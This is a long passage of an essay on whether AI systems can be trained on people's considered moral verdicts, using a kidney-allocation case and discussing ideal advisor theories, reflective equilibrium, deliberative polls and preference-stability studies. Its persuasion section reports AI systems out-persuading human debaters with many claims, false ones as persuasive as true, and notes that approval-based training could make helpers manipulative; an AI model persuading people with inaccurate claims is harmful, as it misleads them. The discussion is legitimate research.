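He also thought that people could leave out judgments they make with hesitation. In the kidney case, Alice may have few judgments she makes without hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that people may well reject a hesitant judgment after reflection, but that this is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. A developer who kept only confident labels would have the same problem, because the confident people may be the ones who have thought about only one of the patients.

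### Asking a better-informed self

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton proposed that a person's good depends on what they would want with full information. In Norlin's (1995) summary, something is good for a person if she would want it for herself once she fully understood, both intellectually and in imagination, her situation and the lives open to her. Brandt's test for a desire was whether it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. This matters because the two selves have different needs. A fully informed Alice has no use for a second medical opinion, but she would want the actual Alice to get one.

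Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must have some link to what motivates them. The other is that our motivations are better when we know the facts.

These theories are about what is good for the person choosing, but the kidney will go to someone else. To apply them here, we have to ask what a fully informed Alice would want the actual Alice to decide.

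### Instructions for a machine

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as far as their wishes agree. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains why an engineer would want something like this. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless unless someone defines a good move in terms a computer could in principle work out. Programmers can then look for ways to approximate it. Idealized reflection is attractive because it sounds like such a definition for values.

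The comment gives the example of a man about to drink a glass of bleach he thinks is water. In the example, an AI system models how he decides, separates his values from his beliefs, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The predicted choice is now water, whereas a system that only predicted his original choice would hand him the bleach.

This would help Alice if she preferred the younger patient only because she wrongly believed that transplants rarely work in people over 55. It wouldn't help if she had all the facts right and still felt torn.

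Christiano's early proposal, indirect normativity, was to define an AI system's goal by a hypothetical deliberation. Some people would get as much time and help as they wanted, review everything the system saw and did, and then rate its behaviour from −1 to 1, where 0 means that nothing of moral importance happened. The system's goal is to get a high rating. Nobody carries out the deliberation, so the system has to act on its best guess about the result. Christiano later preferred to rely on a deliberation that people actually carry out, with AI systems keeping them safe in the meantime.

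Yudkowsky and Christiano propose ways to estimate what people would value, while Brandt and Railton wanted to define a person's good. An estimate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong or vague, so an objection that defeats a definition may matter little for an estimate. But there must still be a fact about what people would value for the proposals to estimate.

### The same start and different conclusions

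Rawls himself accepted that one person might have more than one equilibrium, and that the course of the reflection could affect where it ended. (The oracle condition J = R[J] had the same defect, since more than one oracle could satisfy it.)

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, describe Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who start with the same principle and consider the same cases in the same order. When the principle conflicts with their intuition about a case, Tweedledee ignores the intuition and Tweedledum changes the principle. They could also have put the case aside, or kept the principle and applied it more loosely. Reflective equilibrium allows all four responses, so both are following the method correctly, and they may never agree again.

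To see how often this happens, Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten reflective agents. They represented each case as a string of yes-or-no answers, and each rule as one central case and a tolerance. For kidney allocation, the questions might be whether the patient is under 40, has waited over three years, is a good match and has children. The rule "YYYN, 0.25" gives priority to anyone who differs in at most one of these four respects from a well-matched, childless patient under 40 who has waited over three years.

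Suppose an agent with this rule meets NYYY, an older parent with a long wait and a good match, and feels strongly that this patient deserves priority. The rule doesn't give it, because the patient differs from the central case in two respects. The smallest repair is to change one letter of the central case, making it either NYYN or YYYY. Each of the resulting rules gives priority to five of the 16 possible kinds of patient, but only two kinds get priority under both. Two agents who feel the same way about this patient could therefore reasonably choose different repairs and end up disagreeing about six kinds of patient.

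When the ten simulated agents started with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting with the same rule helped, but they still diverged, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each conflict forced another choice. They converged well when they also shared their habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that real people would rarely have this much in common.

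The simulation may exaggerate the problem. To make sure every agent finished, the researchers didn't let agents reopen cases they had decided. Early choices therefore constrained the agents in a way they wouldn't constrain Alice. The agents also never talked to each other.

T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different conclusions to go back to the point where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. Two runs of Alice could do the same, and one might admit that she had overlooked something. If both still stand by their choices, Scanlon would say that both views may be equally justified, and he doesn't think this threatens objectivity. But if they are equally justified, there is no single verdict on the kidney to give a developer who asks for one.

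Going back over a judgment helps less when people can't see what influenced it. An order effect is a difference in someone's judgment of a case caused only by what they considered before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers in 2015 and found order and framing effects that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that someone who knows about such effects can allow for them. Alice could do this best by planning ahead, for instance by having half of a group read about the younger patient first and the other half read about the older patient first. If the halves disagree by more than chance would explain, the order made a difference, even if every member sincerely denies it.

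### Lives that one mind can't compare

Connie Rosati and David Sobel both doubt that one mind could know, all at once, what each of our possible lives would be like to live. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind the informed adviser as this bird's-eye view of our possible lives, from which we like to think we could choose well between them.

Sobel's argument assumes that you have to live a life to know what it is like. But living one life changes how you experience the next. Someone who has spent ten years on dialysis would probably enjoy an ordinary healthy retirement far more than someone who had never been ill. So the adviser's ranking could depend on the order in which it lived the lives. Wiping its memory after each life would remove this effect, but the adviser would then be unable to compare the lives because it would have forgotten them.

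The comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that an adviser could study an abstract model of each life without living any of them. The model has to be abstract because simulating a life in full detail might create a person. Alice, for example, can know that she would think heroin an excellent idea if she became addicted to it, without treating that as a reason to start. But someone still has to decide which of her future feelings should count, and the commenter admits to having no full answer.

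Sobel also worries that a perfected adviser would find ordinary human life so poor by comparison that it would recommend death. The reply draws on behavioural economics, which finds that people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser that compared our lives with its own would see them as an enormous loss, but an adviser that judged outcomes directly and understood how people experience improvements in their lives would not.

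His remaining objection is that there would be too many voices, since versions of one person idealized in different ways, or from different ages, may give conflicting advice. The comment points out that Yudkowsky planned from the beginning to consider a spread of possibilities. It also recommends Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each version would have a say. This may well be a workable way to decide, but using it means accepting that the versions disagree.

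In the kidney case, Alice has to understand two patients' situations rather than compare every possible life, and she can talk to people who have been through dialysis and transplants. The difficulty is much greater for the verdict she would reach after a century of reflection, when she would be a very different person.

### Why defer to an idealized self?

According to Norlin's summary, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A self that had absorbed thousands of lives might care about things that mean nothing to Alice, so it is unclear why its opinion on the kidney should settle anything for her.

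The philosopher David Enoch raised a more general form of this question in "Why Idealize?". A doctor examines a scan in good light because the shadow is there anyway and good light makes it easier to see. If facts about value existed independently in the same way, we would have an equally good reason to trust people who were calm and well informed. But according to a passage reproduced in *Against utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's work, people who define value by ideal responses usually think those responses make the facts about value what they are, rather than tracking independent facts. In that case, accuracy can't be the reason to prefer the calm and informed response, and its defenders need another reason.

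They can answer that people already want their mistakes corrected. The man with the glass wants water, and he would thank anyone who told him about the bleach. This is a good answer when the mistake is about facts, but it doesn't cover changes the person would not now recognize as corrections. An example is the new view of how much waiting matters that Alice would reach only after thirty years of solitude.

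Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, concludes that the theory mostly reduces to two ordinary observations. We can make mistakes about how to get what we already value, and we can choose how much authority to give the results of various processes or the attitudes of hypothetical people, including hypothetical versions of ourselves. On this view, Alice may defer to her five-day self about the kidney because she thinks five days of that kind are a sensible way to make up her mind, and she may decline to defer to the hermit. But then people have to choose which deliberation to simulate or carry out, and they can't settle that by reflecting more, because they would first have to agree on what kind of reflection to use.

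### What panels can show

Alice cannot go through the same five days twice, because she would remember the first time. Deliberative polls come closest to an experiment, since they measure a panel's opinions before and after a planned deliberation.

Deliberation often changes overall support only modestly. In the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, support for resuming construction rose by 2.2 points. Such a small change doesn't establish that the public already held its considered verdict. If the same people took a side before and after deliberating, anywhere from 2 to 84 per cent of them could have switched, as long as switches towards resuming construction outnumbered switches away from it by 2.2 points.

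A single panel can't show whether another would have reached the same result. To test this, an organizer would have to divide one sample at random into two panels and vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the speakers. With 500 people in each panel, chance alone would often put the results a few percentage points apart, so only a gap of more than about six points would be good evidence that the order had an effect. Even matching results would show only that the public's average view is stable, not that any one person's is. A group's verdict also depends on the rule for combining votes.

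### Good reasons and persuasion

Some ways of changing Alice's mind about the kidney shouldn't count as deliberation. If a charming visitor wears her down, we don't want to use her resulting opinion as a training label. In both approaches, AI systems will increasingly supply the information and arguments that people deliberate with, so their persuasiveness matters.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and human persuaders change people's political views. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the 56 elite debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a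 major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Average change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Another round of the experiment suggests why the AI systems did better. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Earlier experiments summarized in *Evaluating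 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that much of the persuasive effect came from facts, but their results differed on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps.

So the AI systems mainly changed people's minds by giving them information, which is also how good deliberation works. But the number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well, at 75 per cent. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned something. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. These associations don't prove that any particular falsehood changed anyone's mind, but they suggest that Alice can't tell from the feeling of having learned a lot whether she has been reasoning well.

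After five to ten months, the AI systems' average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. But a change of mind that lasts doesn't necessarily deserve more trust than one that fades, because people forget good arguments and can hold on to a false belief for life.

A more useful question is whether Alice would have changed her mind even if the reasons had been bad. Suppose an AI system tells her that kidneys transplanted into 60-year-olds usually fail within a year, and she switches to the younger patient. The researcher then tells her that this is false. If the claim was her reason, she should reconsider. If she keeps her new choice without finding another reason, something else probably changed her mind. A second test is to have two equally capable AI systems argue, one for the younger patient and one for the older, and to reverse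 their order for half of the participants. If participants tend to side with whichever system argues last, their verdicts depend on the order of the arguments rather than their content.

Neither test is enough for a pure argument about values, such as the claim that a 60-year-old has already had a fair share of life. There is no fact to correct, and someone could find the argument convincing in any order and still be misled by clever wording. Christiano suggests relying on the person's own standards over short periods. After each hour, the person estimates what share of what they value would be lost if the person they have become took over. Multiplying the shares that remain gives a score for the whole deliberation, so later hours can't make up for a disastrous one. He expects problems with this way of combining the hours, and one appears over long periods. A loss of 0.01 per cent an hour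 leaves 99.6 per cent after a 40-hour week, 82 per cent after a working year of 2,000 hours, and practically nothing after a century of such years.

For a five-day deliberation, a developer can take simpler precautions by giving both patients equally good advocates, checking the facts before Alice hears them, and making AI helpers write briefly and slowly. The experiment supports brief, slow writing only as a way to make the helpers no more persuasive than a skilled human debater. The persuaders in the experiment were also told to win, and a helper whose task is to inform may have less influence. But training that rewards answers people approve of could make a helper persuasive even if nobody asks it to persuade.

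### One verdict, several or none

If p is near 0 or 1, the kidney question is no harder in principle than the Romney claim. A prediction and a verdict built from subquestions should then agree, and if they don't, at least one contains a mistake that someone can look for.

If p, the chance that a careful deliberation favours the younger patient, is 0.6, the usual tests are misleading. Two careful deliberations would agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, so prediction and construction could give opposite answers without either having gone wrong. Scoring predictions by squared error against a single run, with the younger patient coded as 1 and the older as 0, would barely separate a good model from an uninformative one. A model that knew p exactly would have an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25. A developer who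 saw such results might keep trying to improve a predictor that was already as good as possible.

Building a verdict out of smaller judgments can hide the disagreement even more thoroughly, because a tree of subquestions follows only one course of reflection and gives one answer. If the developer builds five trees and takes the majority answer, it favours the younger patient 68 per cent of the time, and the report looks firmer than any of Alice's deliberations was.

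It would be better to report the spread and what it depends on. A hospital would learn far more from "About 60 per cent of these deliberations favour the younger patient, and most of the others began with the history of the waiting list" than from "the younger patient". A model trained on single runs can learn a figure like 60 per cent, but that figure is as ambiguous as the earlier predictions of 50 per cent. To find out whether it reflects a real spread, the developer needs repeated deliberations on at least some questions. Alice can't repeat hers, so they will have to come from different people, and twenty people deliberating for five hours each would still leave an uncertainty of about 21 percentage points either way. The developer would have to randomly assign the order in which each person considers the issues to tell how much of the spread comes from the order and how much from differences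 between people.

There may also be no verdict, because Alice keeps going back and forth however long she deliberates, or because she concludes that either choice would be acceptable. If the form offers only the two patients as answers, she has to pick one in both cases, and a model trained on her response will learn to give a definite answer where she had none. The form should include "undecided" and "either" as separate answers. The surgeon still has to give the kidney to someone, and can use a rule that the hospital adopted beforehand or draw lots. The hospital should then say that it used a rule or a lottery, and not present the result as what Alice would have concluded.

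## Predicting considered verdicts on value questions

A hospital that wanted to settle the kidney case by prediction would need slow verdicts on some pairs of patients and quick choices on many more. Suppose it recruits 200 people. Some are surgeons and nurses, some are patients and donors, and the rest are members of the public, because someone on dialysis may see four years of waiting differently from someone who has never been ill. Each person makes 60 quick choices between two patients, taking about ten seconds on each, and then deliberates for five hours on each of two pairs. Everyone gets the same briefing on transplants and dialysis, with its parts in random order. The quick choices take about 33 hours in total, and the slow verdicts take 2,000.

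The hospital now has 400 slow verdicts. If it measures how much careful people differ by having twenty of them deliberate about each pair, the verdicts cover only 20 pairs. Spreading the verdicts over 400 pairs would teach the model more about which differences between patients matter, but with only one verdict per pair, nobody could check whether a predicted 60 to 40 split was correct.

For a new pair, the model should output four probabilities for each person: that they would end up favouring the younger patient, favouring the older one, finding either acceptable, or still undecided. The hospital can look at the spread across all 200 people or at the forecast for Alice alone.

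Research on kidney allocation has mostly collected the quick half of such a dataset.

### Correcting quick choices

Much of this research comes from a group around the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), they and their colleagues turned survey answers into weights for an algorithm that matches donors with patients. They presented this as a proof of concept and did not recommend using the weights in a real exchange.

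In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ultimately want to predict what people would say if they were informed, clear-headed and unbiased, rather than survey their quick opinions. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in 1972 that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. Researchers could test his prediction of this considered verdict by giving people the information.

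Their plan starts with asking people which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. In early surveys, the great majority said that race, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all said that urgency and waiting time should. Respondents were divided over dependants and criminal records. The researchers then present pairs of patients in which the accepted features conflict, and train a model to predict each person's choices. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which reveals the differences they consider too small to matter.

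The plan corrects for errors caused by bias, ignorance and confusion. To reduce bias, the researchers hide features such as race. Because a postcode can reveal much of what they have hidden, they then check whether Black and white patients who are otherwise alike get the kidney equally often. To correct for ignorance, they give some participants no background information and others a little or a lot, and measure how the choices change. To detect confusion, they vary the number of features. Someone who gives a feature great weight only when there are nine to consider may be confused, although the feature might actually matter more in that context. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these methods.

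This could improve a quick judgment considerably, but only for errors whose causes researchers know how to vary. If informed participants choose the younger patient 8 percentage points less often than uninformed ones, the model still has to predict which uninformed participants would have switched. In five hours, Alice might also think of a consideration that isn't on anyone's list of features, and an experiment that gives participants more information can't measure its effect.

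### The same patients on another day

A developer has to know a person's answer before correcting it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They hid six repeated pairs among many others and shuffled the layout to make the repeats harder to notice. The larger of their two studies had 52 participants who each answered at least 300 questions. In one of its repeated pairs, as in the kidney case, one patient would gain more years of life and the other had waited longer.

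| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Participants chose patient A 63 per cent of the time. On average, a person departed from their own usual answer 14 per cent of the time. For the three pairs the researchers designed to be easy, the figure was 1 per cent or less. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

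In these data, people departed from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, so even a model that had learned everyone's usual answer perfectly would appear to be wrong that often. Two answers picked at random from the same person's record would disagree more often, about one time in five, given the average and the spread.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. The median answer to this pair took seven seconds, and people took slightly longer when they departed from their usual choice. They changed their minds most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Unfortunately, those pairs also give a developer the most information about how someone balances one feature against another.

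Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of different people. Models of an artificial participant who always followed one rule agreed on 89 per cent.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers trained a model for each person. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for the 147 people for whom both were stable. For the unstable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions separated the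 training data from the test.

The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from choices alone, and ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or something else.

It would help to have some of these people each spend five hours on a difficult pair. If they kept to their simpler rule, it was probably their settled view. If they went back to the features they had dropped, fatigue is the more likely explanation. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes repeated sampling to find deeply held views instead of fleeting ones. Repetition should average out a passing mood, but it can't replace longer deliberation, because each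 answer still comes from only seven seconds of thought.

Longer conversations show how much the quick answers leave out. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney patients. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their judgments. Most thought waiting time mattered, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some thought of the years of suffering on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in turn. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years.

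Such a threshold can reverse a prediction. Suppose a model gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each year of waiting, and that the younger patient in the kidney case would gain ten more years. The older patient has waited three years longer, so the log-odds of choosing the younger one are 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, a probability of 45 per cent. Someone with a five-year threshold ignores both waits, since one year and four years both fall below it, so the log-odds become 1.0, a probability of 73 per cent.

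### A label with nothing behind it

A biopsy can reveal that a model has misread a scan. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, note that a good decision in diagnostic imaging means diagnosing cancer if and only if the patient has it, and that clinical ethics has to define good decisions differently. The 2018 researchers could see that their volunteers were overconfident about political claims because PolitiFact had already checked those claims, but nobody has a list of checked answers for kidney patients.

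The hospital can still have a second group deliberate about the same pair, or look for errors in the briefing. It could also follow the patients for years. If the older patient lived two decades after the transplant, the hospital could correct the survival forecast, but it would not learn how much survival should count relative to waiting. So if everyone who deliberated gave too little weight to waiting, no test on held-out verdicts would reveal it.

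### Arguments that nobody has made yet

In the early 1960s, a dialysis centre in Seattle had places for only a few of the patients who needed treatment. A committee consisting mostly of laypeople chose among those whom doctors considered suitable, weighing their income, occupation, marital status and dependants, among other things. When the public learned of this, critics objected that no committee should rank people by social worth. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to most Americans with kidney failure, which greatly reduced the need to choose.

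A model trained on the committee's verdicts might have correctly predicted that, at its next meeting, the committee would prefer an employed father to a single man without a job. The verdicts were slow judgments, reached by deliberation, and collecting more of them would only have made the prediction more certain. The critics objected to the question the committee had set itself, and a record of its answers would not show that objection. Opinion has not changed completely, and some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed in 2024 still wanted to count a patient's contribution to society.

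The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* similarly questions whether AI could have come up with new ideas in ethics, such as the challenge to classifying deafness as a disability.

A defender of prediction can answer that the ideas behind the Seattle objection were available in 1960. Many people had already written that all lives have equal worth, and a language model trained on their writing might have applied the idea to dialysis. Some moral changes may well have been predictable in this way. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before a certain date, showing it an argument that became influential later, and asking how people would respond. But there are few such cases, and correctly predicting a change in opinion would not show that the change was an improvement.

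People who actually deliberate often miss new arguments too, and Alice would probably not find one in five days. But if thousands of people deliberate, one of them may find one and tell the others. When a model's predictions replace those deliberations, nobody is looking for new arguments. A hospital that relies on prediction should therefore keep some people deliberating about real cases, and collect new labels when they find an argument that the earlier participants never heard.

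### A verdict that nobody holds

With 200 participants and one kidney, the hospital also has to combine the forecasts. Suppose two people each score three patients from 0 to 10. One counts only the years of life a patient would gain, and the other counts only waiting time.

| Patient | First person's score | Second person's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 |

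The average favours B, whom neither person would have chosen. This may be a reasonable compromise, and both might accept it if they met. But neither would have reached it by deliberating alone, so the hospital shouldn't present it as anyone's considered verdict. With only two patients to choose between, averaging can produce the ambiguous 50 per cent again, this time because half the group is certain of one patient and half is certain of the other.

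An alternative is to let the models of different people vote. Conitzer (2023) lists this option in lecture slides, along with open questions such as whose preferences should count and which voting rule to use. Boerstler and colleagues warn that combining answers can dilute minority opinions. Keswani and colleagues also found that a single language model, GPT‑2, trained on everyone's answers predicted individuals less accurately than models trained on one person at a time, for both stable and unstable participants.

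### What models can predict at present

Models can predict quick moral choices fairly well when they have enough data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used about 12.5 million answers from Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare. A model that only counted the lives on each side predicted 57 per cent of the choices, and a neural network predicted 77 per cent. The network had no information about the players, so some of the remaining 23 per cent reflects disagreement between them.

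A model much simpler than the network did almost as well once the researchers added the right considerations. Its earlier version had learned that players penalize people who cross the road illegally. For one dilemma, it predicted that 69 per cent of players would save a cat crossing legally instead of a man crossing illegally, but only 31 per cent did. Agrawal and colleagues found the missing rule, that players usually put people before animals, by looking at where the simple model and the network disagreed. A hospital could use the same method to find five-year thresholds, but it would need a lot of data, because the network outperformed the simple models only with more than 100,000 choices.

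The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, deals with discussion more directly. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticize the statement that wins a simulated vote, and the system then revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people generally preferred these statements to ones by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

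The machine therefore predicts which statement people will like when they read it, which is a fast judgment, and not what they will believe after the discussion. So far, the good results in this field are for quick choices like this one. Attempts to predict views after discussion with simulated citizens, such as the simulation of South Korea's panel on nuclear power, have gone much less well, though nobody had trained those models on deliberated views.

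### Should Alice accept her own predicted verdict?

Suppose the method improves and a reliable model forecasts that Alice would favour the older patient after five days. She now leans towards the younger one. Does the forecast give her a reason to change her mind?

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats a person's future self as a kind of adviser, like a weather forecaster. You treat the forecaster as an expert if learning that she puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent would lead you to put it at 60 per cent too. In general, if P is your own probability, H is any claim about the weather and P′ is the adviser's probability,

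P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H).

If you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you know something the forecaster doesn't. You should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew it too, P′(H | X), where X is your extra information. Elga calls this treating the adviser as a guru. Alice can treat her five-day self the same way. If the older patient tells her this morning that he would rather wait, she should ask what she would conclude after five days if she also knew that.

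Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, you would decide she had gone crazy. Someone who expects to be drunk by midnight shouldn't trust how confident he will be in his driving then. Similarly, Alice should defer only if she expects the five days to improve her judgment. A shocking forecast should make her doubt the model or the deliberation.

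Alice also has only a forecast of her later view. Suppose the forecast is right about her verdict 80 per cent of the time, and she thinks her five-day verdict would be right 90 per cent of the time. If the forecast tells her nothing else about the patients, the chance that the older patient is the better choice is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

That is a good reason to reconsider, but it is far from decisive. The calculation also assumes that the question has a right answer, as the questions in Elga's weather examples do. If Alice doubts that it has one, she can still give the forecast some weight on Carlsmith's grounds, as a choice about how to make up her mind.

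Believing the forecast is still different from deciding. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Both leave you expecting to lose, but they answer different questions. You predict whether you will lose from evidence such as your opponent's strength, but you decide whether to lose by considering what you might gain from it.

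The forecast is likewise evidence about Alice, whereas the three extra years on the waiting list are a reason to choose the older patient. If she simply follows the forecast, she has little to tell the younger patient when he asks why he must wait. *Justifiability and AI* describes Tom, a patient whom an automated system has put near the bottom of the queue for a kidney. Tom wants a reason that justifies his place, and a technical explanation of the system's output doesn't give him one.

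A forecast can inform a decision without replacing it, though, and Hieronymi argues against keeping prediction and decision apart. In one of her examples, a friend who knows you well is confident that you will adopt a child. You believe your friend but haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, the prediction seems more and more plausible, and you don't have to put it out of your mind to decide. For Alice, the forecast could prompt her to look again at the case for the older patient. If she finds that case convincing, she can give it as her reason.

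This works less well when the forecast reveals a weakness. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who expects not to finish a review he has good reason to write. He should make a plan that will get it done or decline the invitation, rather than use the prediction as an excuse. If the model predicts that Alice will favour the younger patient because she will be tired by the fifth day and stop thinking about dialysis, she should take a day off or ask Bob to go over the case with her.

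Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a similar use. A transplant surgeon told them about being woken at three in the morning with a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. They imagine him making a choice and then consulting a model trained on his judgments in hundreds of conflicts, with corrections for ignorance, confusion and bias. Slides published by the National Academies add that people should train such a model when they are calm and have time to think. The surgeon can be more confident if the model agrees with him, and has reason to reflect and perhaps ask for help if it doesn't. The model's agreement is weaker evidence than a colleague's, because it learned from him and may share his blind spots.

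A person should make his own choice before he sees a forecast of it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions and then gave them a supposed AI assessment of their moral views, which was in fact random. Those who read that they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a higher life expectancy. A false forecast can therefore become true by influencing the choice, and a developer who counted such choices as successes would think the model was accurate.

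When the surgeon disagrees with the model's forecast and has no time to reflect, he may reasonably follow it because he is half asleep and would probably judge better when rested. The decision is still his, and he should be ready to give that reason for it. The next day he can review both patients' records carefully, without looking at the forecast again, and write down whom he would have chosen. This considered verdict comes too late for the patients, but the developer can check the model against it.

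## Breaking value questions into parts

The hospital could also build its verdict on the kidney out of smaller judgments, as Alice did with the Romney claim. That claim depended mainly on one choice of measure, but the kidney case involves several value judgments. After the helpers have answered every question, someone still has to weigh the answers against each other.

### A tree for the kidney

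Alice might start with these six subquestions. The answers are only illustrations.

| Subquestion | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many years of life would each patient gain? | Fact | About 20 for the younger, 10 for the older |
| What has the longer wait cost the older patient? | Fact | Three more years of dialysis |
| How soon would another suitable kidney turn up? | Fact | Equally soon for both |
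| Does a long wait give someone a claim to a kidney? | Value | Yes |
| Should age count in itself, apart from the years gained? | Value | No |
| How many extra years of life would outweigh three more years of waiting? | Weighing | Alice has to decide |

Splitting the question makes it much narrower. If Alice adds up the considerations, the older patient should get the kidney only if each extra year of waiting counts for more than 10/3 (about 3.3) years of life. She can also work out how accurate the forecast needs to be. If the younger patient's advantage could be from 6 to 14 years, the break-even value of a year of waiting is between 2 and 4.7 years of life. Someone who thinks a year of waiting is worth one year of life can ignore this uncertainty, but someone who thinks it is worth three needs a better forecast.

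The tree also helps prevent double counting. Age already affects the first answer, because younger patients usually gain more years. Some people will want age to count a second time because they think a 60-year-old has already had a fair share of life. If age has its own row, they have to state that they are counting it again.

The labels aren't entirely reliable, though. The first row looks factual, but a plain count of years gives a year of illness the same weight as a year of good health. If a helper adjusts for health, someone has to decide how much worse a year of illness is.

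Alice can give the last row to a copy of herself, who might ask what dialysis is like and what makes a queue fair, and then has to weigh the answers. However many times they split the question, a person eventually has to say how much one thing matters compared with another. The hospital can take that figure from Alice, a survey or an existing policy, but it can't find it by measurement.

### Reasons that depend on the case

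Some philosophers doubt that helpers can answer the value questions separately. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case, no reason in another and a reason against it in a third. This view is called holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates it with a funny remark. The remark's humor is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humor may be no reason to make it, and if the mood is too gloomy, its humor may be a stronger reason than usual.

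Waiting time might work the same way. Suppose the older patient turned down two suitable kidneys during his four years on the list. His wait may then give him a much weaker claim, or none. A helper who sees only the question "Does a long wait give someone a claim?" will still answer yes, and Alice will pass the mistake on.

Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen, who defend moral principles, reply that the exceptions may themselves follow rules. If only a limited number of facts can cancel or strengthen a reason, Alice can ask one helper to list the conditions under which waiting doesn't count and another to check whether any of them apply. McKeever and Ridge add that people couldn't reliably judge new cases unless morality had such a pattern. Their critics answer that people may have a skill that works in most new cases and fails in very strange ones.

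Brad Hooker, Roger Crisp and others would put the exceptions into the reason itself. The reason would then be that the patient has waited four years, in good faith, without refusing a kidney. This saves the principle, but a reason that detailed may rarely recur. It would also be awkward for construction, because a helper would need to know nearly the whole case to judge one part of it.

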